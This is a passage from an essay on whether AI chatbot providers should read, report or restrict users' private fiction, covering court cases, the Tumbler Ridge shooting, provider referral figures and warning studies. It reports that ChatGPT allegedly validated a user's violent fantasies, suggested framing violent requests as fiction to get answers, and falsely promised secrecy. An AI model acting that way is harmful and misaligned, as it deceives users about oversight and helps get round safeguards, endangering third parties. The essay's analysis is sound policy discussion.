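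*Sharpe* also makes bans easier to justify than *Stanley* does. The Canadian court required only a "reasoned apprehension of harm", and accepted that exposure to such material might weaken an abuser's inhibitions even though the scientific evidence was "not strong". It warned that privacy "cuts two ways", because secrecy protects freedom of thought but also helps people who groom children. The court exempted the diary because it judged the risk to be small, and the exception ends as soon as the writer intends to share the work.

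### Where words alone can be a crime

An Australian case shows how far a ban on written material can extend. Lauren Mastrosa, a former marketing executive for a Christian charity, wrote a novel in which an 18-year-old woman role-plays as a toddler with an older man. In February 2026, a Sydney court found her guilty of three child abuse material offences (1News, *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds*, 2026). Twenty-one advance readers had seen the book (AAP, *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book*). In April, the court gave her an 18-month community corrections order, which is served outside prison. She has appealed the conviction and the sentence (AAP, *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book*).

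Mastrosa's book was not private, so her conviction doesn't settle what would happen to someone who kept a similar story to themselves. But New South Wales law also punishes people who produce or possess such material, even if no one else reads it. The character in her book is an adult, so a classifier built to look for sexual content about minors might reasonably pass a story that an Australian court would treat as criminal.

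American law has no equivalent offence for text. The federal statute in *Anderegg* covers only visual depictions. To punish a written story, prosecutors have to use general obscenity law, which applies to a work that "depicts or describes" sexual conduct. They must prove that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, that it is patently offensive, and that it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. This is hard to prove for a novel but easier for a few pages of explicit role-play with no plot.

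Such prosecutions are rare, but some have succeeded. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld a man's convictions over obscene cartoons and over obscene emails that described the sexual abuse of children only in words. In 2021, a federal judge in Texas sentenced Thomas Arthur, who ran a subscription website for such stories, to 40 years in prison. Both cases involved material that moved between people or computers. The Whorley court distinguished *Stanley* on that ground, so a story delivered from a provider's server is in a weaker legal position than one that never leaves a laptop.

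People who want private fiction left alone usually object to any punishment for unshared text, because nobody was harmed in making it and nobody else will read it. The Canadian judges would accept this argument for a diary but not for every text, since they found that writing that counsels sexual offences against children can pose many of the same risks as pictures. This disagreement is a practical problem for a provider with customers in several countries, because the same unpublished story may be lawful where its author lives and criminal where another customer lives. The cautious response is to apply the strictest rule to everybody.

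### Encrypted stories and models at home

Some services try to make the legal question matter less by preventing their own staff from reading users' stories. NovelAI, where many AI Dungeon players went in 2021, encrypts saved stories on the user's device with a key that depends on the user's login details, so staff can't read the copy the company stores. A user who forgets the password can lose the stories permanently.

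NovelAI's model, like AI Dungeon's, has to receive readable text, so users rely on the company's promise not to log it. NovelAI's stored files are still a large improvement on the searchable archive an ordinary provider keeps, because a curious employee, a hacker or a detective with a warrant couldn't read years of users' stories in them.

A model that runs on the user's own machine removes the need for that promise. Programs such as KoboldAI let people write with open-weight models at home, and with the internet connection switched off, no provider can flag, review or refer anything. The user needs a capable computer and usually accepts a weaker model. This arrangement matches *Stanley* most closely, and Anderegg allegedly made his images this way too. Anyone who defends local models has to accept that they protect a person with far worse purposes as well as they protect an abuse survivor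 writing about the past.

Civil liberties groups have so far concentrated on the police. In December 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, urged chatbot companies to insist on warrants, fight bulk demands for users' chats, and tell users when the authorities ask for their data. These protections are valuable, but a provider could adopt them all and still have its own staff read flagged stories and refer some to the police without being asked. Richards and Cohen would go further, because they also object to oversight by companies.

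### The provider as co-author

A stationer never learns what a customer writes in a notebook, whereas a provider's model writes a large share of every story. Critics of the notebook comparison can argue that this makes the provider a co-author, with a co-author's rights, including the right to refuse to help write a story it finds repugnant. A co-author has also already seen the manuscript, so it seems odd to call it spying when the company looks at sentences its own product wrote. The company may also be blamed for those sentences, as Latitude and OpenAI were.

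The first of these points is right. A provider can train its model to refuse a request, just as a ghostwriter can turn down a chapter, and defenders of private fiction lose little by conceding this. But the right to refuse doesn't include a right to read or report what users write, and software can refuse without showing the story to anybody. Latitude's current filter, for example, blocks some replies in private stories without a penalty or a human reviewer.

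An employee who opens the file of a private session learns things no person at the company knew before, including whatever the user typed about their marriage or their childhood. Only a program took part in the session, so the claim that the company has already seen the text is weaker than it sounds. The model's half of a story makes little sense without the user's half, so a reviewer can't inspect the company's own work without also reading the customer's. Co-authorship of one story also wouldn't justify searching the user's other stories, which AI Dungeon's reviewers could do after a flag that looked correct.

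A provider can also argue that users consented, since its terms say that staff may review their sessions. This is a better argument than co-authorship, particularly now that people who dislike the terms can use an encrypted service or a local model. The argument's strength depends on whether users understood what they agreed to and had a comparable alternative. The AI Dungeon players of April 2021 learned about the reviews after they had written their stories, and the private alternatives available to them ran on much smaller models.

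Reporting is even harder to justify on the basis of authorship. If a ghostwriter came to believe that a client was planning a real murder, most people would approve of the ghostwriter going to the police. The justification would be the danger to the victim, and it would apply equally if the ghostwriter had only overheard the plan on a train. A provider that wants to read and report private stories therefore needs to argue from danger, and to show that it is common enough, and visible enough in the text, to justify reading the stories of people who pose none.

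## The case for reviewing flagged sessions and reporting danger

People who want providers to review and report start from a duty that most people accept. Someone who learns that another person is in serious danger, and who can help without much sacrifice, ought to help. A provider whose staff have read a believable plan to kill somebody knows about the danger and can call the police. If it closes the account and tells nobody, it shares some responsibility for any killing that follows, though far less than the killer.

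Unlike a phone company, which doesn't listen to calls, OpenAI can't plead ignorance about a session that its software has flagged and its staff have read. If its model encouraged the user's plan or helped to improve it, the company also played a part in it.

This argument applies to warnings a company already has, but doesn't show that it should look for more. NovelAI's staff cannot read the stories it stores, so the company does not break this duty by failing to report them. Supporters of review need a further premise. They usually argue that a company whose product will discuss almost anything with almost anyone should expect some users to reveal real plans, and is careless if it never checks. That seems right for a general assistant, but less convincing for a horror-writing app, whose customers want violent stories.

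### The therapist's duty

American law does not usually require people to rescue strangers. The best-known exception for warnings comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, thought he was rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

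Her parents sued. The California Supreme Court held that when therapists determine, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, they must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step, depending on the case. Justice Mathew Tobriner answered the objection about confidentiality by writing that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," a line lawyers still quote.

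A chatbot provider is only partly like a therapist. The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, but a ChatGPT user is a customer whom nobody at OpenAI has met. Therapists train for years to assess patients, and the court acknowledged that even they are poor at predicting violence. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients at a time and can ask one of them what they meant by a worrying remark. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and its reviewers have to work from a transcript.

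In some respects, though, the company is better placed than a therapist. It has an exact record of everything the user typed, which is more complete than any therapist's notes. It can also search months of conversation in seconds and consult mental health experts.

California later narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood but had not said which one. He killed a child within a day. The court found no duty to warn, because the threat identified no particular victim. Under a 1985 statute, therapists could be held liable for failing to protect a victim only if the patient had made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A threat to attack a school, without saying which one or when, would probably not qualify. The provider of a general chatbot will see many such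 threats, and the worst case so far was of this kind.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Some saw signs of real violence to come and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police.

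The managers decided against a referral because they concluded that the messages did not meet OpenAI's threshold at the time, a "credible and imminent" risk of serious physical harm to others. The company banned the account and later told AP that it had identified the account while looking for "furtherance of violent activities".

Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. At least 25 other people were wounded. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the police had made her name public, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*.

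OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. Later that month, it said it would have referred the messages under rules it had since adopted, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). It also promised direct contact with the Canadian authorities and better detection of banned users who return. In April, Sam Altman wrote to the town to apologise for OpenAI's failure to alert the police, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026).

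The case is strong evidence for referral but weaker evidence for scanning more conversations. The software found the account eight months before the attack, and the reviewers were worried enough to argue with their managers. The failures came afterwards, in the decision not to refer and in the ban, which left a possibly dangerous person free to sign up again under less scrutiny.

It's also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The RCMP said afterwards that officers had been to the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that were later returned to their lawful owner. A call from OpenAI might have given the police enough information to act, or they might have just added it to an existing file. Outsiders also don't know how often the same employees recommended referring users who went on to hurt nobody.

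### The lawsuits and Ottawa

In March 2026, the parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in British Columbia's Supreme Court, alleging that the company had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was planning a mass attack (Fortune, 2026). Other families sued in California. By September, there were 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed the newest ones on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation.

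British Columbia itself sued on September 21. The province wants money for a replacement school, mental health care and other costs, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give it the chat history. OpenAI cited privacy, but its critics thought it should have disclosed the conversation sooner.

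The most detailed allegations are in an amended complaint filed on December 8 by Mark Stacey, whose wife, Shannda Aviugana-Durand, was the educational assistant killed at the school. Stacey alleges that OpenAI's investigations team recommended a referral and that the company rejected it twice, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation. OpenAI denies that motive and says Altman was not involved. In a motion dated December 6, OpenAI said that the model had declined more than 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts, that it had urged her to seek professional help in over 500 messages, and that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff. OpenAI appears to cite the last figure because California law requires an identifiable victim. The court has not ruled on liability, and a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case is set for February 11, 2027, according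 to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

The plaintiffs rely partly on the *Tarasoff* duty, but they also allege that ChatGPT made things worse by going along with the planning. If a court agrees, OpenAI could be liable for a harmful product even if it had no general duty to report its users.

Canada's federal government began by putting pressure on OpenAI. It raised its concerns within weeks of the attack, and OpenAI responded by promising further steps. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported the government's reaction in September, after new details of the chats appeared in the press. Ottawa said the details raised "serious questions" about the company. Legislating is harder. An online harms bill introduced in 2024 would not have helped much,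 because it was written for social media and excluded private messages, and it lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

Canada already has a model for a reporting duty. Since 2011, companies that provide internet services to the public have had to notify the police if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone is using their service to commit a child pornography offence. The law expressly does not require them to search for such offences. Parliament could write a similar duty for threats of violence, but it would have to define the trigger. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is workable for an illegal image, which is itself the offence, but a violent conversation is usually legal, so the company would have to judge what its author will do next.

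### Were the chats fiction?

The publicly known chats were partly fiction. *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (The Canadian Press, 2026), which describes Stacey's complaint, reports that Van Rootselaar repeatedly asked ChatGPT for stories in which she carried out shootings, and that it wrote a series of them, including one set in a shopping mall. Someone who read only those stories would have found it hard to decide whether to report her. Writers rarely cast themselves by name as mass killers, but people do put themselves into violent daydreams, and most never act on them.

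Other messages were not fiction. In the spring of 2025, before the ban, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT she thought about carrying out a mass casualty attack. When the model replied that many people have dark thoughts without intending to act on them, she corrected it, writing, "I sometimes think about actually doing bad things, I just haven't." *'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026) describes these exchanges from court filings that became public on December 8. In other messages, she said she had access to firearms and was going to carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall, a real shopping centre in Alberta. She also asked how people online would see her after an attack.

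A third kind of message was harder to classify. Van Rootselaar asked whether wanting to be a terrorist was a normal sexual fantasy, and ChatGPT allegedly called such fantasies a "valid fantasy lane". The plaintiffs also allege that she presented some violent requests as fiction to get answers, and that ChatGPT had suggested doing so. Mother Jones had published a similar claim in September without describing its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026).

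If all this is accurate, a rule that exempted any session containing a story would have protected Van Rootselaar. She had said plainly, outside any story, that she thought about doing it, so a reviewer had reason for alarm without treating the stories as confessions. This supports reading flagged passages in context, but not referring people for a story alone.

The public record is limited, partly because the plaintiffs chose which messages to quote. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI fought to keep the logs sealed until a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered their release on December 3, with redactions for guidance on weapons and explosives. The filings don't establish which of these messages OpenAI's reviewers had read when they debated a referral in June 2025. That matters a lot for judging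 the managers' decision, but less for judging the company, which had all the messages.

### Two arrests in Florida

Two other cases show what can happen when a company does report a user. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He listed her hobbies and the places she went, and described a plan to wait for her in a gym car park, shoot her if she rejected him and then kill himself. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to investigators in Florida, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site.

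In August, Zhou pleaded guilty in Palm Beach County to charges including threatening to kill or injure someone and cyberstalking with a credible threat (EFE, *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia*). The court gave him eight years' probation, with electronic monitoring at first, but did not record a conviction (Thế Duyệt, 2026, *Tâm sự với ChatGPT suốt 2 tháng về kế hoạch sát hại*).

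Zhou's case is close to what supporters of referral hope for. The messages named a real woman, a place and a deadline, and he said he had sent her photographs of guns, which gave the police something to check outside the chat. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, and his lawyer said he owned no guns, despite what he had told ChatGPT. Even so, a company that had known about those messages and not reported them would have struggled to justify its decision to the woman's family.

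The other case is more troubling. On September 26, 2026, Carli Heller of Bonita Springs wrote to Claude that she would attack the local sheriff's office, according to the arrest report described in TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary*. Anthropic's systems flagged the message, a person reviewed it, and the company passed it on. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) appeared in early October. Deputies arrested Heller at home, and she said she used Claude like a diary. She faces a felony charge and up to 15 years in prison, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026).

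A reviewer who reads a plain threat to shoot up a named police building has good reason to report it, and the deputies had good reason to visit. It is less clear whether she committed a crime. Florida's law on written threats covers a message sent in a way that lets another person view it. In *She used Claude as a diary*, a post on a site for programmers, slabb (2026) argues that her messages met this condition because Anthropic's policy allowed reviewers to read them. If a court accepts that reasoning, the monitoring that found the threat will also have helped make it a crime, even though the same words in a paper notebook would have been legal.

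A person can support the report and oppose the prosecution. Officers can check whether someone has weapons and means what they wrote, and then leave. But once a provider has sent a report, it has no say in whether they stop there. A company deciding whether to report someone should count the likely police response among the downsides, even when its suspicion is reasonable.

The Zhou and Heller cases show that providers find direct threats in private sessions and that the police act on them. But as far as the published accounts show, neither person was writing fiction, so we can infer little from their cases about what would happen to a novelist.

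### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo pointed out, it didn't say how many conversations its staff had reviewed to make those referrals, how many referrals led to arrests, or how many concerned people who turned out to be harmless. It also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so it's unclear whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge.

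Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so 200 referrals is one for every four million users. Any particular thriller writer is very unlikely to be referred. But a large share of the referrals could still be mistakes, and staff presumably read the sessions of many more people before choosing those 200.

OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases as evidence that referrals work. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, as Rijo recounts, concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about attacking the police and killing his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. The man's lawyer denies his client's guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only what the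 man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

If the lawyer is right, the procedure has a serious defect. In a role-play, the model's lines often make clear that the scene is fictional, and the user's half alone could read like a confession. Sending both halves would take OpenAI almost no effort. It would also let the police see whether the model had encouraged the user, which the company may be less keen to show.

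OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, with data and anonymised examples. It hasn't committed to publishing what police found when they visited or how many of the people referred were never charged, and an outsider would need both to judge the policy.

### Abuse reports and the law behind them

The CyberTipline counts are older and much larger. OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024, 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, a 79-fold rise in one year and a 69% rise in the next.

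The 79-fold rise in OpenAI's reports over a year overstates any increase in child abuse among ChatGPT users. OpenAI told Wired that it had invested in its capacity to review and report, that more of its products had begun to accept images, and that its number of users was growing. Closer review can produce more reports even when abuse is no more common. One person can also account for many reports, and the totals don't show how many reports led the police to a child in danger. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of AI-related reports in 2025 after scanning material it had collected to train its models. NCMEC said that those reports lacked the details investigators would need.

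The increase is still evidence that people upload a lot of abusive images to chatbots. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI reported 126,226 pieces of content in those 126,597 reports, or about one file per report. The reports overwhelmingly concerned files, and these figures don't show how many stories OpenAI reports.

American law partly explains the emphasis on files. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires a provider with actual knowledge of apparent CSAM on its service to report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. Large companies that knowingly and wilfully fail to do so risk fines of up to $850,000 for a first failure. Since 2024, the duty has also covered apparent sex trafficking of children and attempts to entice them. The federal definition of CSAM covers only images, so a written story about an invented child does not trigger the duty by itself.

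The same statute does not require providers to monitor their users or search for such material, so OpenAI and Anthropic scan voluntarily. The lack of a requirement is partly a matter of constitutional law, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government. If Congress ordered companies to search, courts might treat the companies as government agents and throw out the evidence they found.

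OpenAI says it also bans users who try to get the model to write sexual stories about children, and reports them to NCMEC when there is apparent CSAM, such as an abusive image uploaded during a role-play. Under this policy, a person who writes such a story without images risks losing the account but should not expect to be reported for the story alone. Supporters of monitoring can defend this distinction because an abusive image of a real child is evidence of a crime and reporting it may help investigators find the child, while a story about an invented child gives them no victim to look for.

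The statute may not cover chatbots. It takes its definition of a provider from the laws on electronic communications, including the Stored Communications Act, and Judge Corley wrote in her December ruling that OpenAI had failed to show that this Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding whether to seal documents, so her finding may not apply in other contexts. But if chatbots fall outside the definition, their operators' reports are voluntary too, and Congress would need to amend the statute to require them.

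A legal duty to refer violent threats could copy this structure, in which the duty begins with actual knowledge and providers have no duty to search. But a company that reads nothing never acquires that knowledge, so the law would burden most heavily the providers that already look. Adding a duty to search would close the gap, but it would also end services like NovelAI. If providers could be fined for failing to report but never for reporting needlessly, they would send the police every case they were unsure about, including many that were fiction. A more sensible law would protect providers that decide carefully, whether or not they report, and require them to publish the outcomes.

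### Will people stop asking for help?

The oldest objection to reporting is that it drives away the people who most need to talk. Justice William Clark argued in his *Tarasoff* dissent that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or hold back, and that violence might increase as a result. Some evidence supports him. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states with and without laws requiring therapists to warn, and estimated that the laws increased homicides by about 5%. This is a single study, the states differ in many other ways, and findings about therapists may not apply to chatbots. Still, it is a reason to doubt that more reporting must mean fewer deaths. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) warned, a month after the attack, that automatic reporting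 is "more complicated than it sounds".

Supporters can answer that the loss depends on where a company sets the threshold. Someone who tells a chatbot about shameful thoughts, or writes a revenge story after a bad week, loses nothing if the company refers only people who appear to be planning to hurt somebody. Talking to a model is also a weaker safeguard than talking to a therapist, who may be able to change the patient's mind. By OpenAI's count, Van Rootselaar received more than 500 suggestions to seek professional help, and they didn't stop her.

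This answer works only if users know the threshold. ChatGPT allegedly told Van Rootselaar, "I'm not calling the cops. I'm not turning you in," and agreed that she could tell it anything without anyone knowing. The second assurance was false, because OpenAI's staff could read her messages. If a company lets its model promise secrecy, users confess under a false belief, and when an arrest makes the news, other users learn to distrust what the model tells them about privacy. When someone starts to describe a real plan, it would be better for the model to explain that a person may read the conversation.

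Self-harm is a different case because the person in danger is the user. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy given how private conversations with ChatGPT are. There were other good reasons not to refer them. No third party needs protection, a visit from armed officers can itself endanger someone in crisis, and a suicidal person who expects one has a strong incentive to stop talking. The number of cases also made referral impractical. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

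OpenAI soon made an exception for children. Altman wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. An adult has a stronger claim than a 14-year-old to decide who finds out about their despair. According to Corley's ruling, Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT she was a minor struggling with her mental health. Calling a parent or a doctor might have been a reasonable step for her too, even if the concern was well below the threshold for calling the police.

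## The case for restricting the model instead of watching the writer

Restricting the model is a middle course between ignoring a private story and having someone read it. A provider controls what its own model writes, so it can keep the model from producing forbidden text without finding out who asked for it. Latitude's present policy for unpublished stories works this way. Supporters of this approach think a provider may decline to co-write certain scenes, but that nothing further should happen to the user.

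The main advantage of restricting the model is that mistakes do less harm. A novelist whose paragraph is wrongly blocked can reword it or write it themselves, whereas a wrongful referral can bring the police to their door. A provider can therefore use a stricter filter if the filter only blocks text. But the milder consequences also tempt providers to block too much. Few customers complain about a paragraph that is slightly duller than it should have been, so a provider can over-block for years without hearing about it.

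### Refusals and second attempts

Most refusals come from training. Human graders or other models score a model's sample replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Models trained mainly to accept or reject requests handled crime fiction badly, because a novelist and a poisoner can send the same question. In August 2025, OpenAI described a different approach for GPT-5, called safe completions, in which graders score the content of the reply and reward the model for helping as much as it safely can. A novelist whose character poisons her husband might then get the whole scene without a workable poison or dose. The user's intent matters less under this approach, because the scene would be of little use to a real poisoner.

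The model can leave out details that would be dangerous in real life. This doesn't help when a provider forbids a scene because of what it depicts, as with sexual content about children. No omission would make such a scene acceptable, so the model has to refuse or take the story somewhere else.

A provider can also check the model's replies before the user sees them, as Latitude does when it generates several candidates and delivers one that passes its filter. If the filter rejected 30% of the replies to a particular scene, and the rejections were independent, the chance of losing four candidates in a row would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, so the user would nearly always get a reply. In practice the rejections aren't independent, because the model writes every candidate from the same story, and a scene heading toward forbidden content will keep failing. The method is therefore good at removing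 the model's accidental lapses, the kind that got some AI Dungeon players banned, but it can't do much for a scene that the filter misclassifies. It also multiplies the computation needed for each turn, and the writer never sees the discarded replies.

OpenAI announced a blunter limit on October 30, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reported that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, even when the detail is available elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons. OpenAI wrote that the limits apply "regardless of a user’s age or reason for asking." This avoids misjudging a writer's motives, but it denies a novelist researching a real massacre the same help it denies a would-be imitator. Users can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, so the limits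 should hinder a novel about the survivors less than one narrated by the killer.

### Ending the chat

Constantin reported that when ChatGPT ends several chats because someone seems fixated on violence, OpenAI may also temporarily pause the account. Anthropic takes a milder approach. In August 2025, it let some Claude models end persistently abusive chats, partly in case the models have a welfare of their own. The user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

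Ending a chat is still a limit on the model if nothing else happens to the writer. OpenAI's version becomes a penalty once the company counts ended chats, because it has to record whose chats they were. The thriller writer, whose plot needs an obsessed narrator, could temporarily lose access this way.

### Warnings that point to help

On November 16, OpenAI announced warnings for people who seek sexual abuse material. These go further than a refusal because they come with a 24-hour suspension. OpenAI also removes the conversation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), and repeated violations can lead to a report to the authorities. Removing the conversation makes sense when someone has been looking for abusive images, but if the system wrongly flagged a novel, the writer could lose weeks of drafts.

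The best evidence that warnings change behaviour comes from Australian experiments reviewed by CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes. Researchers built a working bodybuilding website, attracted young men to it through social media, and placed fake adverts there for "barely legal" pornography, a lawful stand-in for abuse material. They randomly assigned men who clicked to go straight to the entrance page or to see a warning first. Of the 100 men who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter, compared with 48% of the 99 who read that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. A later trial used a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded sexual images of women. Of the 102 men who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter, compared with 43% of the 177 who saw one.

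*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* used the same kind of decoy with 474 men and added messages that encouraged them to get help. Three quarters of the unwarned men tried to enter, compared with 35% to 47% in the warned groups. Offering help therefore seems to work about as well as mentioning arrest, so a provider may be able to deter customers without threatening them.

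Those trials measured one click on one site. A much larger project on Pornhub in the UK displayed about 4.4 million warnings between 2021 and 2023 to people whose searches suggested an interest in abuse material, and later added a simple chatbot that directed them to a helpline. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that almost 82% of the sessions with a warning had only one. But they had no data from before the warnings began, they counted sessions rather than people, and they couldn't tell whether anyone had gone to another site. They could link only 68 calls and chats with the helpline to the chatbot's roughly 2.8 million appearances, or about one in 41,000.

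Wording may improve that rate. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) describes a 70-day experiment on Ahmia, a dark web search engine, in which researchers rotated eight warnings and a neutral message among people who searched for any of 1,281 banned terms. As the title indicates, what the message said affected help seeking.

Interviews with men arrested for viewing indecent images of children are more discouraging about warnings. *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* reports that most of the men had never seen an online warning, and that those who had did not find it effective. They said they closed the page, clicked the back button or ignored the warning. However, the sample was biased against warnings, because men whom a warning had stopped would be unlikely to be in it.

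A provider can choose whom to warn without reading what they wrote. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) reports a test of this on Pigg Party, a Japanese chat app popular with teenage girls. Software used patterns such as who contacted whom to predict which users would break the app's rules on sexual grooming or be groomed themselves. The app then sent a random half of the high-risk users a gentle reminder of its rules. Among women, the reminder cut violations by about 22% in the first two weeks, and some effect lasted for 12 weeks. It had no significant effect on men, who are more often the predators, and it stopped working on people who received it three times.

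None of these studies tested fiction. The users were looking for images or talking to real people, and someone writing about an invented child may react differently. A survivor writing about her own abuse may also feel accused by a message meant for an offender.

### Different rules for teenagers

In a September 2025 post, Sam Altman wrote that ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide by default, but should help an adult write a story depicting one. For users under 18, OpenAI would train the model not to discuss suicide or self-harm even in creative writing. The stricter rule is understandable, since a teenager in crisis can easily present a question as a story. But it also prevents ChatGPT from helping a 16-year-old write about a friend's suicide.

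OpenAI is introducing separate weapons rules for teenagers too. On October 30, it said that ChatGPT would stop giving them practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless and the account shows no sign of violent intent. The change was due to begin within weeks. It will also affect fiction, since a teenager writing a heist story won't be able to get practical details about the alarm from ChatGPT.

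The limits on what the model writes for teenagers appear to work better than the alerts to parents about what teenagers write. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The model refused explicit sexual role-play in these tests. But when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, the parent accounts received no alert. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk overall, so the refusals don't show that the model's other limits work.

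Rules that depend on age are hard to reconcile with the promise not to identify anyone. Torney and Radesky explain in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that the teen mode starts automatically for users known or suspected to be teenagers. OpenAI's software continually estimates age from signals such as behaviour. An adult it mistakes for a teenager can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. An adult who wants to write a novel about suicide in private may therefore have to identify themselves first.

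The same problem affected OpenAI's plan for erotica. Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults that December. The company moved the launch to early 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the age-prediction system at one stage misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. At that error rate, a provider must either serve erotica to many minors or require many adults to submit documents proving their age.

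### Studying chats in groups

A provider that never looks at sessions can't easily tell whether its limits work, but removing names from the sessions it does look at protects writers' privacy only a little. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that developers using its models scramble each user's email address or username into a code before sending it to OpenAI. The code stays the same from one session to the next, so the developer can still trace activity to one person.

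Anthropic's Clio is more ambitious. It produces descriptions of what large groups of users are doing, so that staff can study use without opening individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described the system in *Clio* (2024):

1. A Claude model extracts basic attributes from each conversation, such as its topic and language, under instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software turns the topic summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups those that lie close together.
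3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations.
4. A model checks the descriptions for anything that could identify someone, and the system arranges the remaining groups into a hierarchy that staff can browse.

Clio might show an analyst that many people are running Dungeons & Dragons campaigns without showing anyone's campaign. The researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented chats whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. That is good enough to show which kinds of story are common, but Clio may still describe a particular group incorrectly.

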